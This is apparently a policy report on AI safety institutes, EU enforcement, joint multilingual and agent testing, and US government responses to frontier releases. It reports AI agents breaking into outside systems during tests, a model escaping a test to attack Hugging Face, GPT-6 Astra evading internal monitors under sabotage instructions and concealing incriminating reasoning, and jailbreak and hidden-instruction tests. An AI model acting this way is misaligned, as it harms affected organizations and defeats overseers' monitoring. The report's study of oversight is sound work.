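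In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, as had several Chinese companies. Their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that summer. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts of the incidents insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

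On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first request and that the office was analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Some reports, such as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), called this an investigation, which it was in the everyday sense. But in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as something the Commission could do next. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation of a model under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. It may have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but it could hardly have withdrawn a well-known model without the public noticing.

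The incidents also exposed a dispute about what the Act covers, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to a model that escapes from a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, the official said, but they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

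Both sides can cite the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from developing a model, which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The lawyers could reply that this duty applies only to a provider whose model is already on the market. No court has ruled on the question.

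If the lawyers are right, the AI Office cannot demand an unreleased model for testing. It would get access only at about the time of release, when the British institute has already done its most valuable work.

### What the record says about access and candour

The European record gives some support both to the view that developers show more to a tester without regulatory powers and to the view that only a legal power makes access reliable.

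The copyright requests are the clearest evidence that legal power helps. The Commission had asked companies informally, and some had not replied. OpenAI and Anthropic had given voluntary accounts that the Commission found thin, so it asked them formally and got written answers, though nobody outside the Commission knows how good those answers are. The British institute has achieved a lot without a legal right to any model, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, which had held its powers for only four months.

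It is unclear whether enforcement has made developers more guarded. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that supervision was "very cooperative" before August. He does not claim that providers have become less open since then, though he would have had some interest in saying so. More worryingly, the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, although providers must report serious ones. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

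She offered the innocent explanation that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic's experience supports her. The company found its three break-ins only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review more than 140,000 of its test runs, and it then made the break-ins public. A regulator cannot tell a company that hides an incident from one that has not noticed it, and better monitoring would help only with the second.

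The Commission may also have rewarded candour by not sending the August safety requests to developers who were already talking to it. This gave the others a reason to talk. It suggests that a regulator can have informal relations with the companies it supervises, though it is impossible to tell how much those developers revealed.

Anthropic's offer of its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, fits either theory. ENISA cannot fine an AI developer, which might have made the offer easier. But Anthropic may also have wanted to offer access before it had to. It made the offer before August 2026, when, as Virkkunen pointed out at the time, access would become mandatory where necessary.

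A proper test of the two claims would require comparing what the AI Office could examine after demanding a model with what the British institute could examine after receiving the same model voluntarily. It would also require knowing whether companies' incident reports became shorter or later after August. Neither kind of evidence is public, and four months of letters are too little to show whether fines increase or reduce evaluators' access.

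As in Britain, a legal right to access a model would help less if the US government objected to the testing. An American developer ordered to withhold a model might prefer a fine from the Commission to a conflict with its own government. In June 2026, after the United States cut access to some AI, Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

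## Consortiums and joint tests in other countries

Several governments built their safety institutes onto existing organizations. South Korea used a state research laboratory, Singapore a university centre and Japan a technology promotion agency. None of these institutes can punish a developer, and they involve companies in different ways. Most of them test models together, and these joint tests are the best public evidence on whether two institutes get the same result from the same test.

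### South Korea's institute and its 24 partners

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported a plan to start with ten people from ETRI and some staff on loan, and to add about 20 later. Being part of ETRI gave the institute researchers from the first day, but at the opening, The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* noted a shortage of people for international work.

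Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security and the institute's first director, said it would help local companies reduce the risks that hold back their global competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, 2024). Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* also describes the institute as both evaluating the risks of AI systems and helping Korean companies expand abroad. Its testing and promotion roles conflict, as NIST's do. Lenient assessments might help Korean companies' sales for a while, but foreign customers would have little reason to trust an institute that never found fault.

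On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to work with the institute on research, policy and evaluation. They included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT, Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Kim said each had presented what it could contribute.

Korea's consortium is less than a tenth the size of NIST's, whose members sign a research contract with rules on inventions and publication. According to Korea AISI's *Collaboration*, the Korean members work in small groups on particular projects. This should make it easier to see which members did what, if the institute publishes the results.

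The Korean consortium is also closer to policymaking. Under a framework the institute has proposed, the consortium would report to the government and advise it on technology and policy, and the government would guide the consortium. The institute would bring its findings into international discussions. Kim said that members would share solutions so that safety regulations "do not become obstacles".

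As in NIST's consortium, companies bring knowledge that officials need, but they could also steer the work to suit themselves. In a group of 24, a few large firms may have a lot of influence. The universities can challenge these firms if they don't depend too heavily on them for research money.

### What Korea's AI Basic Act changed

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's safety institute a statutory basis, which the American institute still lacks. Article 12 lets the Minister of Science and ICT operate a safety institute. It lists the institute's tasks, which are to analyse risks, to research policy, evaluation methods and standards, to cooperate with other countries, and to help developers meet the Act's safety requirements. It does not let the institute demand a model or order a developer to change one.

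Those powers belong to the ministry. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, and report the results to the minister. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Under Article 40, the ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation.

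A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. The European Commission, by comparison, can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros. A Korean fine would mean little to a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold, so the ministry will rely more on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

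The Act also makes Kim's assurance about regulation harder to rely on, because the minister who operates the institute also enforces the safety requirements. A developer that asks the institute for help might reasonably wonder whether its admissions will reach the ministry's investigators. British developers have a similar reason for caution, because their institute may share findings with regulators, but in Korea the same minister is responsible for both the institute and enforcement.

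### India, Japan, Singapore and Canada

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of academic institutions. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology funds it through the IndiaAI Mission, which selects research projects on topics such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted that people in India were thinking about AI in health, education and agriculture as well as its safety. A network suits these varied interests because each university can work on what it knows best. It is less suited to testing a model in the two weeks before its release, which requires a single team with secure access and an existing relationship with the developer.

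Japan's institute has its office at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and a council of officials from several ministries coordinates its work. This should help guidance reach the ministries that supervise hospitals, factories and schools, though it also means more people have to agree. The institute originally planned to leave research to others, but by early 2025 its staff were running models on Japanese prompts and checking the answers themselves.

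Singapore's government put $37 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and designated it the country's safety institute two years later. Companies do not join the institute, but many belong to the AI Verify Foundation, a separate organization that maintains Moonshot, the open-source testing tool the institute uses. Korea, by contrast, put its institute at the centre of an industry group.

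Canada promised C$50 million for an AI safety institute in 2024 and divided the research between two organizations. The National Research Council, a government agency, carries out projects that the government requests, so officials can get answers to their immediate questions. CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects that academics propose, which can address problems officials have not thought of.

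| Country | Who pays | Who decides | Are companies members? | Part in the joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Government, through ETRI | Science ministry | Yes, of the consortium | Ran its own variations on agent tests |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | IndiaAI Mission | The network is built on academic institutions | None; not a member of the international network |
| Japan | Government | Council of ministries | No | Ran tests in Japanese |
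| Singapore | Government | Government agency and host university | No, but many belong to a separate foundation | Designed and ran most of the language tests |
| Canada | Federal government | Government for one part, CIFAR for the other | No | Translated, scored and analysed |

The joint tests show that these institutes can evaluate models, but not that any of them can get a frontier model before its release. All the models the institutes have named in these tests had open weights, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission to test them.

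### An international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first results included a joint mission statement, a statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

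A little over a year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reason for the new name, which is that the science of measurement has to keep pace with the technology. The network was also following its two best-known members, the British and American institutes, which had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes the joint tests fairly well, because the institutes designed them mainly to study testing methods.

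### Three institutes test one model

For the pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to compare their methods, so they chose public tests that were already too easy to reveal much about the model. These included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about short texts. Some SQuAD2.0 questions have no answer in the text, to test whether the model makes one up.

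SQuAD2.0 uses a score called F1, which combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall R (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published each institute's scores.

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Approach to SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
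| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first results were 6.5 points apart. They shared code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to different limits on how much the model could write and different ways of extracting its final answer. If a model reaches the limit before stating its answer, a scoring program can mark it wrong even when its reasoning was good.

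After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American score, slightly more than the two margins of error added together. The British team used a different set of examples from the other two, which may explain the remaining gap.

The differences on SQuAD2.0 were deliberate. The American team spent more time improving its instructions, and the same model scored 9.4 points higher than in the British test. If a government had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, and the others may be closer to what a casual user gets. A regulator that writes a score into a rule must therefore also specify how to obtain it.

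The agreement on GSM8K is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be, because Singapore's team knew the other scores before it corrected its own. The fault it found was real, but people look harder for mistakes when their result differs from everyone else's. An error that all three teams shared would have attracted no attention.

The American and British institutes' joint tests of OpenAI's o1 that year could not settle the matter either. According to NIST, the two ran "separate but complementary" tests, which covered more than repeating each other's work would have but produced fewer scores to compare.

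### One answer, two judges

The next exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, from French and Japanese to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Singapore ran the models, and each institute checked the answers in the languages its people knew.

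On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A developer that tests only in English could badly overestimate how well its safeguards work.

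The institutes also had another AI model judge every answer, because human review is slow and expensive. Its verdict differed from the human one for 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the Japanese team's tests, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the automated judge missed 40 of them. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30. It flagged no acceptable answers in either set, so an institute could rely on its judgment only when it flagged an answer. It missed unacceptable answers often because they opened with a warning before giving the harmful information.

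Human reviewers disagreed too. When English and French reviewers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, the English reviewer thought the advice was too vague to use, but the French reviewer thought someone could act on it. Canada's team judged Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so. Two institutes can therefore run the same software on the same prompts and report different safety scores.

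It is unclear how much this matters. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. But most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers could see the automated verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it too often. In their next exercise, the institutes kept the automated verdict on a separate sheet.

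The exercise also had a cyber part, in which Britain ran Mistral Large on the public test Cybench and on a private French test. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand this time, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

### Testing agents together

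In July 2025 the network published its first results on AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part in the tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed a criminal task by refusing it and an innocent one by completing it safely. The better of the two agents passed 46% of the time on average, and the other 23%.

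These low scores include tasks that agents failed without doing harm, either because they refused an innocent request or because they could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed for such practical reasons. In Farsi, the Canadian team found that agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it. The team expects agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as they become more competent, unless their safeguards also improve.

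Even figures from the same runs can differ. The Canadian chapter gives the better agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French chapter gives it as 60%. The two teams may have used different rules for tasks that nobody could score. The gap is small, but larger than some of the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to detect.

Britain led the cyber part of the exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the AI Office ran the tests with Britain and Australia. The office can fine developers, but here it was one tester among several. The three members began with identical settings for two open-weight models and then changed one thing at a time. They used the US institute's version of Cybench and an easier test set called Intercode.

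The choice of test affected the results most. In one set of runs with the standard instructions, one model solved 67.5% of Intercode's tasks and 10.5% of Cybench's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million made almost no difference. That may not apply to stronger models, which kept making progress with higher limits in the British institute's later tests.

When the testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, one model succeeded less often and the other was barely affected. Giving every model the same temperature may therefore look fair but put one at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their summary. South Korea's team found no significant effect when it varied the temperature of one of the agents in the fraud and leaks tests.

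The testers also found faults in the tests. One Intercode task included an instruction to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Every institute that used the same version of the task would have the same problem, so their scores might agree closely and all be wrong. Reproducing a result is therefore no substitute for reading what the model did.

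Seah and colleagues report the cyber results by model and setting, not by institute. The pilot on Llama is still the clearest published comparison of institutes' scores, but it used easy questions with known answers. No joint exercise has published such a comparison for a long cyber-attack or a test of biological knowledge, whose scores would matter more to a government.

### Shared guidance and the American role in 2026

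Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. The idea came from the earlier agent tests, in which models had trouble judging what was private and who should see it.

The network as a whole has concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 it published a list of principles its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, estimate their uncertainty, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The members could not agree on how much to disclose when a test concerns dangerous capabilities.

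Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document for independent evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, record the results and make them comparable with those of other evaluators. Much of this advice addresses problems the joint tests had exposed, such as those involving scoring rules and the settings under which a model produces its answers. The guidance is voluntary, and its value will depend on whether institutes and private testers include the same details when they publish.

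The United States remains a member. NIST announced the February principles on its site in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the Seoul guidance builds on a NIST document about evaluation. The American and British institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The American institute has therefore kept up its work on methods and its partnership with Britain, though it took no part in the 2025 tests of agents.

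The American institute's position in the network has become awkward. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible and withhold only details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. By then, the White House had told the American institute to stop publishing its model assessments. Members may still exchange results in private, but outside researchers cannot repeat an American test without its settings and scores.

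## What can follow when a test finds a serious risk

In most legal systems, an institute's finding that a model is dangerous does not oblige anyone to act. Suppose testers examine a model two weeks before its launch and find that it can take over and shut down a company's network. They tell the developer, a large American company that sells its models worldwide, and ask it to delay the launch.

| Legal system | Who learns of the finding | Who must act | Who may delay the release | If the developer refuses to wait |
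|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The developer, ministers, and any agency or regulator the institute tells | Nobody | The developer | No penalty, though the institute can publish |
| US federal government | The developer, the institute and the agencies that helped with the test | Nobody | The developer; the Commerce Department can also restrict access through export controls | No penalty for ignoring the institute, but defying an export-control order is illegal |
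| European Union | The developer, and the AI Office if it ran the test or someone informs it | The developer, which must assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer; also the Commission, though lawyers dispute its power before a model goes on sale | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, if it breaks the Act |
| California | The developer, and the public through a summary of its risk assessments | The developer, as far as its own published framework requires | The developer | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if it breaks its framework or misleads the public |
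| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

If the British or American institute finds a serious risk, the developer can still launch the model on schedule. The US federal government also has export controls, which it can use without waiting for the institute to test anything. It can therefore use its strongest power with little involvement from the people who know most about the model.

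EU law requires the developer to deal with the risk. The Commission can punish a developer that doesn't, though perhaps only after the model goes on sale. California and New York require the developer to follow a safety plan that it writes itself.

### Influence without legal force

The best documented result of a finding is that the developer fixes the problem privately. When the US institute found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same year, the British institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack it again. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers.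 The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger.

This works well for safeguards because the developer usually wants them to work too. In the hypothetical case, the testers have instead found a capability that the developer may have spent months building and hopes to sell.

Publishing test results can help people who have no say in a model's release. The British institute's report on GPT-5.5 pointed to government work on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", a rush of software fixes, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A company that read the report could start preparing its own systems even though OpenAI had released the model. Other agencies can spread such a warning. After the Zero Energy tests, the National Cyber Security Centre explained to British organizations what the results did and did not prove.

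Governments can also refuse to buy a model. The US institute's agreement with the General Services Administration could give its tests some influence over purchases, but there is no known case of a developer losing a federal contract because of one. The Pentagon did use its buying power against Anthropic in March 2026, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, but this followed a dispute over safeguards rather than a test. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic sued and a federal judge paused the designation. Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing the company's Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

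### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a warning led the US government to act within about a day, but the warning came from a company. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who used it for cyber-defence. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

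Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat. Anthropic did not comply, and that evening it received a letter imposing export controls.

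Axios attributes the letter to the White House, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. News Anyway adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and that any foreign national would need a licence to use either model. The White House probably led the decision, and Commerce had the legal power to carry it out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

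Although the order did not bar Americans from using the models, Anthropic shut them down for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The evidence for such a drastic step looks thin. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

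Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. Still, the government could have checked the central claim by giving the same task to a few older models, the kind of comparison its own institute routinely makes.

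The institute's tests apparently had little influence on the order, but they had a clearer role in the model's return. While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The institute then tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the institute's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

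If that is accurate, the old safeguards were already very good and the case for the suspension was weaker than officials believed. But the claim comes from the company, and the institute has published no assessment that would let outsiders check it. The tests are also the closest American example of an institute supplying evidence to a regulator, since the Commerce bureau that administers export controls reviewed the risks before lifting the controls on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable the next day. Neither side has explained how much the tests influenced the decision.

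Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic is right about the other models, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. A common scale might not have settled the argument in June, but it would have clarified what the two sides disagreed about.

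### A request that OpenAI accepted

Less than two weeks after the Fable order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI started with about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. The company complied but objected to making this the normal procedure.

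The US institute then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was legally correct, because OpenAI was under no order. But a month earlier, an administration official had said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic had also just lost its best product for 18 days. One person familiar with that case called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

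GPT-5.6 is the clearest American case of a government test taking place between a model's restricted launch and its wide one. Because the institute published no results, the public cannot tell whether the test found a serious problem, found nothing, or mainly gave officials time to decide.

### Who restricted GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made the decision on Astra under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, after internal tests, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. A model reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

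The evidence came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. In one test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to successfully attack a version of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a private security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that last result to argue for a lower rating but did not, which makes its judgement more credible.

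OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards. It released the model on 3 September but initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders planned for later. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for launch.

The government reviewed Astra before release, as Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." There is no public evidence that the review or a government order caused the restrictions, which OpenAI attributes to its own framework. The rules for the review are secret, so officials may have asked for changes in private.

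OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a company's framework can delay a release and limit who gets a dangerous capability, at least when the company applies it seriously. But the company also decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI still released Astra, which may have been reasonable because it also broke safety restrictions less often than the older model. Government testers could not have overruled that decision if they had disagreed.

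The institute's finding could lead the developer to rate a model above a threshold in its framework. The Astra record has no example of this, because OpenAI based its rating on its own tests and Irregular's.

### Where American enforcement sits

A company's framework has some legal force in California. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that violates its framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

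California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These are mostly cases where something has already gone wrong, such as a catastrophic risk that has caused harm or a model that has deceived its developer outside a test. A finding that a model could carry out a cyberattack, as in the hypothetical case, would probably not count as an incident.

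New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers and the governor dropped that ban from the final version. The ban would have given the institute's finding legal weight, because a developer that released a model after being warned of a serious risk would have struggled to argue that the risk was reasonable.

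The penalties in both states are small. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be 3%, or 300 times as much. A developer is more likely to fear the publicity of a lawsuit than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer had ignored a warning, but it would probably come too late to stop a launch two weeks away. It could still influence the next release, especially if auditors ask to see what government testers found.

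The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony and can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC cannot license a model or set a general safety standard. But if a developer assured customers that its model was safe while holding a test result that showed the opposite, that result could be evidence against the developer.

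The voluntary White House Accord with AI companies, announced that same month, is formally much weaker, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the signatories, the Associated Press reports. California can sue a developer for breaking its published safety plan, but nobody can sue a signatory merely for missing one of the accord's deadlines. The accord might gain a little legal force indirectly, since the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had kept its promises.

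### Private auditors and government testers

Private evaluators already do work that government institutes could not easily do alone. Besides Irregular's cyber tests, the non-profit SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology before release. Its tests included a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, so private testers can get access as deep as a government's. Having more testers also makes it more likely that one will find a flaw, and less likely that one tester's mistake will mislead everyone.

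Governments bring classified knowledge of weapons and attacks to testing, and they do not depend on the developer for income. Both advantages matter most when a test finds a serious risk. According to the Associated Press, AI companies can limit what private evaluators see or stop using them. Under a voluntary agreement, developers can also refuse a government tester, but they cannot replace it with a more agreeable one and still claim that the government has checked their model.

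Outside testers chosen by the company can replace the government institute in checking whether a risk has been fixed. OpenAI relied on its own outside red-teamers to confirm the repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and although they may have done the job well, the company had selected the people who judged its fix.

The danger of displacement is greater in the United States, where the institute has stopped publishing and the accord gives it no stated role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that it weakens independent checks to let companies police their own models without making clear what government testers are for.

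Financial auditing offers a possible compromise. American companies that sell shares to the public also choose and pay their auditors, but the law requires the audits, and since 2002 a public oversight board has inspected the auditors' work. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would give the US institute a comparable task, certifying private AI auditors. Under the accord, an auditor who found the attack in the hypothetical case would presumably tell the developer and its board, and the government might never learn of it.
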